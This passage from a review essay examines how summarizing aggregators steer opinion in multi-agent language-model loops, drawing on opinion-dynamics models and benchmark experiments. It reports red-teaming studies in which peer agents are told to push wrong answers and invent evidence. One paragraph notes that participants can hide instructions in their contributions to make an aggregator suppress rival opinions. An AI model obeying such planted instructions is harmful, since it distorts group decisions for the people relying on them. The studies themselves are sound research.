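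A designer rarely knows either. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any fixed weights would improve the result across a wide range of networks, including very segregated ones, and for any amount of reliance. They prove that practically no weights do if the aggregator updates quickly, but a range of weights does if it updates slowly enough. This is because when the aggregator updates very slowly, the final opinion approaches its first output, which it produced before the network or its own feedback could distort anyone's opinion. A fast aggregator keeps taking in opinions that the network and its earlier summaries have already shaped.

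Slow updating is useful, however, only if the first summary was fair. Suppose each agent puts a weight of 0.3 on the aggregator and splits the rest equally among all the agents. Averaging alone would count every opening opinion equally, so unequal weights in the summary can only make their influence less equal. Slower updating makes this worse, since raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the first summary's share of the final opinion from 25% to 75%.

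Favoring the smaller camp can also make the result worse. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when people rely only slightly on the aggregator, giving the smaller camp more than half the weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but hurts when segregation is low or very high. In the example where one camp is twice as large as the other, giving the larger camp more than 80% of the weight makes the result worse at every level of segregation.

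They also compare a single aggregator for all topics with a separate one for each. If each camp has first-hand information about only one topic, separate aggregators that draw on the informed camp for each topic improve the results on both. Replacing these with a single aggregator that uses the same weights for both topics makes at least one result worse. This partly follows from the setup, in which people who know nothing about a topic start with an opinion of zero, and others average it in as if it were informed. For a loop, this suggests summarizing each part of a problem from the agents who worked on it, provided the designer knows which agents those are.

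### Hiding the distance between camps

So far, each summary has been a single number. *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (Araújo, 2026) instead treats a summary as a map from the actual distribution of opinions in the group to the distribution that readers perceive. A summary might present two camps as one moderate position, place them closer together than they are, or get their sizes wrong.

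Araújo's agents respond to an opinion according to its distance from their own. On a scale from −1 to 1, they move toward opinions less than 0.6 away, ignore those between 0.6 and 0.9 away, and move away from those at least 0.9 away. The strength of attraction equals the distance, and the strength of repulsion is η = 0.4 times the distance. The spread of the perceived distribution therefore matters, whereas under plain averaging only its mean would.

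Suppose half the group is at −0.5 and half at 0.5, and the summary reports only the mean, 0. A share λ of the influence on each agent comes through the summary, and the rest comes directly from other agents. For an agent at 0.5, the calculation has three steps:

1. Its own camp has no effect, because the distance is zero. The other camp is half the group and 1 away, so direct contact pushes the agent outward with a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2.
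2. The summary's position is 0.5 away, close enough to attract, so it pulls the agent inward with a strength of 0.5.
3. The two forces balance when (1 − λ) × 0.2 = λ × 0.5, which gives λ = 2/7, or about 29%.

Below this threshold, the camps move apart, and in the simulations they reached the ends of the scale, while above it they moved together and agreed. The summary turned polarization into consensus even though the mean it reported was exactly right. Agents who would have rejected the other camp's position never saw how far away it was. This is a case of collapse because the camps agreed for a reason unrelated to which of them was right.

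In this example, the threshold is the same even if the summary doesn't merge the camps completely, as long as it shows each camp at less than a fifth of its true distance from the mean. With two such camps, the threshold is η/(1 + η), so it falls to zero if agents merely ignore distant opinions, as in the bounded-confidence model. Any amount of attention to the summary would then start to bring the camps together. With three camps, the threshold also depends on their sizes and positions. For camps at −0.5, −0.3 and 0.5, with 30%, 30% and 40% of the group, the threshold is about 18%.

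Checking that a summary resembles the discussion might not reveal the problem. In Araújo's model, an agent ignores an opinion just under 0.9 from its own but moves away from one just over 0.9, with a strength of 0.36. Two almost identical summaries could therefore have quite different effects if they place an opinion on opposite sides of that threshold. Real agents probably don't have such sharp thresholds, so tiny differences would have smaller effects.

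Araújo did not fit the model to data from language models or people, so 2/7 is an example and not an estimate for any real group. Araújo also assumed the repulsion, which Dhayalkar's measurements of language model agents only partly support.

### Getting the camps' sizes wrong

A summary can also place both camps correctly but misreport how many agents are in each. Let q be the true share of agents in the camp with the higher opinion, q̂ the reported share, and Δ the distance between the camps. As long as direct contact between the camps repels and the summary attracts both, Araújo shows that the group's mean moves at a rate of

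λ·(q̂ − q)·Δ

Suppose two camps start at 0.47 and −0.47, with 55% of agents in the higher one. With λ at the threshold of 2/7, the distance between them stays constant. The group's mean starts at about 0.05. If the summary puts the higher camp's share at 52%, the mean falls to −0.11 after 20 units of time. If it puts the share at 61%, the mean rises to 0.36. An aggregator that makes the camps look more balanced than they are thus moves the group toward the minority, and one that exaggerates the majority does the opposite. Neither error affects whether the camps come together or move apart.

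The second error may be more likely, since *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that summaries from every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

Misreported sizes do less damage if agents simply average, because the errors stop mattering once the camps merge and hold the same opinion. The mean shifts by a total of (q̂ − q) times the opening distance, so reporting 52% instead of 55% would move it by only 0.03. A leaning toward b is more harmful in the long run because it continues after the agents agree.

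### One shared summary or many

Some errors are random, so that one summary overstates support for a claim and the next understates it. Their effect depends on whether all agents read the same text. Suppose the aggregator in the minimal model has no leaning, but each summary misses the group's mean by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ. If everyone reads the same summary, everyone moves by the same mistaken amount, and nothing pulls the group back. After t rounds, the standard deviation of the group's mean is

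w·σ·√t

With w = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, this is 0.11 after 20 rounds, however many agents there are. If ten agents instead each read a separately written summary with its own error, the errors partly cancel in the group's mean, and the figure falls by a factor of √10 to about 0.035. The agents then never quite agree, because their summaries contain different errors each round, but they stay within a few hundredths of one another.

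Araújo derives the same contrast for the attraction model. The variance of the group's mean doesn't depend on the number of agents when they share a summary, but is proportional to 1/N when each of N agents has its own. In a simulation with 800 successive summaries, the standard deviation of the mean was about 0.03 at every group size with shared summaries, and about 0.001 for 960 agents with separate summaries.

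These results hold only while the errors are small enough that every agent moves toward the summary it receives. Giving each agent a separate summary creates more chances that an agent will get one too far away to move toward. When Araújo allowed occasional large errors with separate summaries, this happened to at least one agent in 20% of runs with 30 agents and 94% of runs with 480. With a shared summary, it happened in only 2% to 6% of runs.

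Separate summaries also can't cancel an error they share. Liu, Chen and colleagues' formula for the effective number of voters applies here too, so ten summaries whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 are equivalent to only about three independent ones. Ten copies of one model may make different random mistakes, but they are probably all biased toward the same b. Writing ten summaries instead of one would then reduce the random error but not the drift toward b.

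## How far the aggregator steers the final answer in experiments

In theory, a slightly biased aggregator can shift a group's answer a long way, because the agents keep reading its summaries. In most experiments, though, the aggregator reads a set of answers only once and its output is final. These experiments show how much the aggregator affects the answer in one step, but not whether its influence builds up over repeated rounds.

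### A central agent that rewrites the answer each round

Choi and colleagues put an aggregator inside the loop. In one of their designs for groups of five, a central agent reads the other agents' answers in every round and writes an updated answer. This design had the lowest average accuracy of all their group methods, and it did worse than a single agent with both models.

| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
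|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Average member of an all-to-all debate, 2 rounds | 64.9% | 61.1% |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central agent, 3 rounds | 66.1% | 60.5% |
| Central agent, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

After two rounds, the central agent was about as accurate as the debating agents were before they voted (third row). The other group methods end with a vote among five agents, whereas the central agent seems to produce a single answer. If so, it ranked poorly largely because its method lacks a final vote, and its ranking is little evidence of how well it combined what it read.

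Qwen also lost accuracy mostly on calculations. After two rounds, the central agent scored 43% on arithmetic, against 81% for a single agent, and 73% on word problems, against 87%. On the other five benchmarks it averaged 68.5%, between a single agent (67.2%) and a vote (69.1%). The 512-token limit on replies may partly explain the losses, as it may in the all-to-all debates. The instructions may also matter, but Choi and colleagues publish a prompt only for ordinary debate, not for the central agent.

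A stronger model reduced the problem but did not remove it. With Qwen2.5-32B, the central agent scored between 80% and 83% on word problems, while a vote scored 94%. On a sentence-completion test, both scored 86.7%.

Llama's results are more worrying for a long loop. On medical questions, its central agent's accuracy fell from 69% after two rounds to 65% after three and 58% after five, while a vote on the first answers would have been right 82% of the time. We would expect this decline if each rewrite loses something that later rounds can't recover. But accuracy in Llama's all-to-all debates on the same questions also fell with more rounds, though by less, so the central agent is not the only possible cause.

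This design also differs from one with a shared summary, in which the agents keep and revise their own answers. Choi and colleagues mention debate with a separate summarizer as future work.

### Changing the aggregator but not the sources

Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, arranges models in layers. Each model in the first layer answers alone. Each model in the next layer reads all those answers and writes a merged one, and so on until a single aggregator writes the final text. With six open models and three layers, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. A GPT-4 evaluator compares each system's answers to the benchmark's 805 everyday requests with those of an earlier GPT-4, and the score is the win rate, corrected for answer length.

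The models Wang and colleagues tested are now old, but one of the tests is still useful. They kept the same six models as sources of answers and used each in turn as the final aggregator. They then kept Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator and used one model at a time as the source.

| Model | Alone | As aggregator | As source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
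| WizardLM 8x22B | 51.3% | 52.9% | 63.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9% | 48.4% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 34.4% | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| dbrx | n/a | 41.5% | 55.1% |

Changing the aggregator moved the score by up to 20 points, about twice as much as changing the source. Being good at answering didn't make a model good at aggregating. WizardLM was the best model alone and the best source, but as an aggregator it gained less than two points over its solo score, while Qwen1.5-72B gained almost 23 over its own.

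Wang and colleagues measured how much wording the final text shared with each source answer, and it tended to share more with the answers that the evaluator rated highly. In one of their examples, the aggregator also leaned toward its own text. A user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". Qwen1.5-110B's own answer was rated 0.35 out of 1, and WizardLM's, which mentioned the song's 12 weeks at the top of the US chart, was rated 0.99. When Qwen merged the six answers, it reused much of its own but added the chart fact, and the result was also rated 0.99. In a loop, an aggregator's reuse of its own text would pull the group toward its position, while its borrowing from other agents would spread their good material.

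### Better sources or more varied ones

Mixture-of-Agents is based on the assumption that different models contribute different strengths. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* by taking all six answers from WizardLM, a version they call Self-MoA. With the same aggregator, Self-MoA scored 65.7%, against 59.1% for answers from six different models. The table above suggests the same result, since WizardLM as the only source scored 63.8%, against 61.3% for mixed sources with the same aggregator.

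To compare the value of good answers with that of varied ones, Li and colleagues tried about 70 mixtures of three smaller models and fitted

accuracy after merging = α × quality + β × variety + γ

Quality is the average accuracy of the sources, and variety is roughly the number of distinct answers among the six. The researchers expressed both in standard deviations, so α is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when quality rises by one standard deviation, and β is the same for variety.

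| Benchmark | Quality (α) | Variety (β) |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge exams | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Predicting what code does | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Competition math | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Quality and diversity among the answers both helped, but quality mattered more each time. Adding a different model does more harm than good if it lowers average quality by much. When two models were about equally good, combining their answers had mixed results. On the general-knowledge exams, three answers each from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B led to a score of 70.7%, compared with 71.3% for six Llama answers and 69.0% for six Qwen answers.

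The aggregator made much less difference here than in the Mixture-of-Agents test. Using a specialist in the task as the aggregator instead of a general model added 1.9 points on code and 1.4 on math. One likely reason is that these questions have short correct answers that an aggregator can copy, whereas on AlpacaEval it has to write a whole reply that a judge will compare with another. Merging could also lower accuracy. A math specialist was right 69.6% of the time alone, but accuracy fell to 68.4% when the general model merged its answers.

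Li and colleagues also tested a version in which the aggregator repeatedly reads its own output. Three of its six input slots hold copies of its current merged answer, which deliberately favors that answer over the new ones. This version did about as well as merging all the answers at once. After 30 answers from Qwen2-7B, adding answers from an equally good model still raised accuracy by about two points, while adding answers from a weaker model lowered it by more than 1.5 points. The repeated text therefore did not lock in the result, although no other agents were reading the merged answer and revising their own.

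### When variety helps

An aggregator can also pick one of the answers and leave it unchanged. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that whether a varied group is worth having depends on how well the aggregator picks. Let M be the average quality of a group's answers and O the average quality of the best answer in each set. If an aggregator picks answers with an average quality of Q, its selector quality is

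s = (Q − M) / (O − M)

Picking at random gives s = 0, and always picking the best gives s = 1. Rearranging the definition gives Q = M + s·(O − M).

Now compare a group of different models with copies of the single best model, whose answers have an average quality of μ. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that the copies' answers are so alike that there is nothing to choose between. The varied group is then better when M + s·(O − M) is greater than μ, which means

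s > (μ − M) / (O − M)

Suppose the varied group's answers average 60 out of 100, the best answer in each set averages 80, and the strongest model alone averages 70. The threshold is then 10/20 = 0.5. If the aggregator's picks average 65, s is 0.25 and the varied group does worse than the strongest model alone. If its picks average 75, s is 0.75 and the group does better.

The assumption about copies is doubtful for many tasks. On hard math problems, one model's attempts often differ, and in the Self-MoA test, merging six WizardLM answers beat a single one by more than 12 points. If the best of several copies averages O_c, which is above μ, the threshold becomes

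s > (μ − M) / [(O − M) − (O_c − μ)]

With O_c = 75, the threshold in the example rises from 0.5 to 10/15, or about 0.67. If the copies' best answers are as good as the varied group's, variety isn't worthwhile with any selector.

### Picking an answer or writing a new one

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 open-ended tasks, such as designing software, writing fiction and drafting policy. Three agents answered each task. Then either a panel of three other models picked the best answer, the agents voted for one, or Claude Sonnet merged all three into a new text. The panel compared the result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the group did no better than Opus alone.

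In the groups with a panel, the same models that picked the answer also scored it, which favors picking. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring with two independent judges.

| Agents and aggregation | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku, panel picks | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, panel picks | 0.810 | 0.611 |
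| Three copies of Opus, panel picks | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet merges | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The main results kept their direction, but the effects were much smaller. The gaps between set-ups shrank by 53% to 67%, though Maryanskyy and colleagues describe this as a drop in win rates. For instance, the gap between picking and merging fell 53%, from 0.631 to 0.299, while the win rate for picking fell only from 0.810 to 0.611. Some of the change may come from less decisive judges, since ties count as 0.5 and the two independent judges called a tie in 77% and 50% of comparisons.

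Merging may also have done poorly because Sonnet wrote the merged answers, while the baseline came from Opus, the stronger model in the same family. When the panel picked an answer, the text stayed exactly as one of the three strong agents had written it, so the comparison changes both the method and the writer. A fairer test would have the same model pick an answer in one run and merge the same answers in another.

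Wang and colleagues ran a test like that and got the opposite result. Qwen1.5-110B scored much higher when it merged the six answers than when it picked one. A merged text can include a fact that only one source mentioned, as in the song example. But merging three short stories, or three software designs that make different choices, is more likely to produce something incoherent. In the recursive self-aggregation experiments, repeated merging improved answers to math and programming problems, which also suggests that the task matters.

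The models' relative strength can't be the whole explanation. Qwen1.5-110B was weaker than WizardLM on AlpacaEval, but when it merged WizardLM's answers, the results beat the originals. No experiment has varied the task, the method and the aggregator's strength separately, so it is too early for a general rule about whether to pick answers or merge them.

### How many agents support an answer

A picked or merged answer could also depend on factors unrelated to quality, such as how often an answer appears. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, using a representative agent that reads five peers' answers and gives the final one. They told some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong option, inventing evidence if necessary, while the rest answered normally. All six agents used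 the same model.

| Peers arguing for the wrong option | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers at all | 42.2% | 46.8% | 54.1% |
| 0 of 5 | 42.5% | 53.8% | 58.7% |
| 1 of 5 | 42.8% | 51.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 40.8% | 47.8% | 54.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 26.5% | 41.2% | 36.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 13.3% | 29.3% | 23.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 8.3% | 19.5% | 15.2% |

On hard science, math and engineering questions, one or two misleading peers made little difference, but Qwen's and Claude's accuracy dropped sharply once misleading peers were a majority. When all five peers opposed the right answer, GPT-4o lost more than half of the accuracy it had alone.

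Reasoning models could also be misled. Ko and colleagues made o4-mini the representative and used GPT-4o for the misleading peers. On questions about race that gave too little information to answer, accuracy was 99% with no misleading peers, 67% with three and 28% with five. The representative was harder to mislead on similar questions that stated the answer in the text, where accuracy was 99%, 88% and 72% with the same numbers of misleading peers.

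A majority vote would have done even worse than the aggregators in the middle rows. When three of five agents give the same wrong answer, a vote is always wrong, while GPT-4o was still right 41% of the time. The instructions also encouraged deference by telling the representative to answer based on the other agents' responses and not to explain its reasons. Some versions also told it to combine the collective input into one conclusion. A representative instructed to solve the problem first might be better at resisting wrong answers.

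### Length, style and repetition

Ko and colleagues also lengthened the explanation given by a single misleading peer from one sentence to three paragraphs. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about ten points on questions that stated the answer in the text, but hardly changed on the ambiguous versions. Qwen2.5-7B lost three or four points on both kinds. A longer explanation has room for more arguments, so this isn't purely an effect of length, but all those arguments were for a wrong answer.

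More capable peers were more persuasive. When three misleading peers used Qwen2.5-14B instead of Qwen2.5-7B, a Qwen2.5-7B representative's accuracy on the exam questions fell from 30% to 23%. Telling misleading peers to sound like experts or to present evidence further lowered the larger representative's accuracy, but not the smaller one's. Ko and colleagues tested no remedies.

To isolate the aggregator's effect, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, collected solutions to 220 competition math problems from groups of three models, with three solutions per model. They then changed only how they presented these solutions to the agents choosing an answer. On average, at least one solution was correct for 83.6% of problems, but a majority vote chose a correct answer for only 72.2%.

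To remove the effect of how many solutions gave each answer, the researchers showed the agents one solution for each distinct answer. They then had a model rewrite every solution in the same plain prose while keeping its reasoning and length. Rewriting raised accuracy by about 1.4 points on average over 12 combinations of agent and group, with changes from a loss of 2.8 to a gain of 5.7. Style therefore seems to have had a small effect on which answer an agent chose in this test.

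Repetition had a clearer effect. After an agent had chosen an answer, Lee and colleagues asked it to choose again under different conditions.

| Second presentation | Wrong choices that changed | Right choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 44.2% | 11.7% |
| Solutions in reverse order | 48.3% | 14.0% |
| Exact copy of a rival solution added | 56.2% | 18.9% |
| Different solution with the same rival answer added | 59.8% | 19.1% |

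Agents given an exact copy, which contains no new information, abandoned 18.9% of their right choices. That is 7 percentage points more than when they were simply asked again. The choices were already unstable, as the first row shows, and without that baseline an experimenter might attribute the whole 18.9% to repetition.

Agents that chose wrongly were much easier to sway than agents that chose correctly, and the remedy relies on this difference. It first presents the three agents with one rewritten solution per answer, and if they all choose the same answer, that answer is final. Otherwise, each agent chooses again with its own answer shown once and the strongest rival shown twice. An answer wins if at least one agent has stuck to it and a majority now supports it. If no answer qualifies, the method returns to the agents' first choices.

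The method beat a majority vote by 3.2 to 6.2 points in the four groups of models, even though the votes used more computation. When a correct answer was available but the vote missed it, the method found it 54% of the time. It also kept 98% of the vote's correct answers. Applying it to the final step of multi-agent debates and of Mixture-of-Agents raised accuracy too. But Lee and colleagues tested it only on math, with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and left the earlier rounds unchanged.

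The simplest lesson for a summarize-and-revise loop is to list each distinct answer once, with its reasons, so that agents judge the reasons without seeing how popular each answer is. This suits math problems better than political questions, where a summary should also report how many people hold each view.

### Minority opinions

The underrepresentation of minorities that the DeliberationBank study, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, found in single summaries from all 18 models could compound in a loop. Suppose a summary reports only a fraction r of a minority's true share p, and in each round a fraction w of the agents adopt opinions in proportion to the reported shares. The minority's expected share then changes as

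p(t+1) = (1 − w)·p(t) + w·r·p(t)

With w = 0.5 and r = 0.8, each round multiplies the share by 0.9. A minority of 20% would shrink to about 12% after five rounds and 7% after ten, even though each summary would omit only a fifth of it. These numbers are invented, and agents with strong reasons for their view might not switch so easily.

Political parties face a similar problem, because their official position has to represent members who disagree. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, builds agents from the records of Swiss lawmakers and has agents from the same party deliberate, to test whether the resulting statement covers more of the party's internal views than its official communications do. Coverage is a useful standard for an aggregator when a question has no correct answer, because a group could agree on a statement that leaves out many of its members'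 views.

Participants can also attack an aggregator by hiding instructions to the model in their contributions, for example to suppress a rival opinion. In another chapter, Gudiño-Rosero studies these attacks in experiments that use data from a 2023 deliberation in the United Kingdom and vary the balance of opinion and the style of attack. According to the chapter's title, reasoning makes models more robust to such attacks.

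### Letting the group correct the summary

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, gives participants more control over the summary. People write their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. Rankings of the drafts determine which one the participants criticize, and the model uses their criticism to write new drafts.

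Here people respond to the summary by correcting it, whereas agents in the usual loop revise their own answers. Someone whose view is missing can therefore say so before the summary influences anyone else. Choosing among several drafts also limits the damage from one bad draft. Neither step guarantees fairness, because a majority might rank a statement highly even if it ignores the minority.

The protection would probably be weaker in a group of language models. Participants can object to a slant only if they notice it, and agents that are copies of the aggregator share its leanings, so they might rank the slanted draft first.

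### What a single step can't show

Lee and colleagues come closest to measuring the aggregator's influence alone, because they held the answers fixed and varied only how they were presented. Wang and colleagues kept the same source models but changed the aggregator, and Maryanskyy and colleagues kept the same three agents but changed how the group reached its answer. These experiments all end with the aggregator's output or a choice among the presented answers, and the original agents never revise in response to a summary. Choi and colleagues ran several rounds but did not compare different aggregators on the same first answers.

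The difference matters because the effect of an aggregator's leaning builds up slowly. Suppose two groups start with identical opinions, but one aggregator favors 0.9 and the other 0.3. In the minimal aggregator model, with w = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the groups' means would be 0.03 apart after one round and 0.38 apart after twenty. A researcher who stopped the experiment after the first summary could easily mistake the gap for noise.

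An experimenter could measure this by starting many pairs of groups from the same texts, changing only the aggregator within each pair, and running them for at least ten rounds. A third set of groups could read a program's tally of the answers, with one randomly chosen argument for each. If groups with different aggregators moved steadily apart while those with the tally stayed near their usual course, the summaries would be responsible. If the gap stopped growing after a round or two, the agents' own opinions would be limiting it, as the anchored model predicts.
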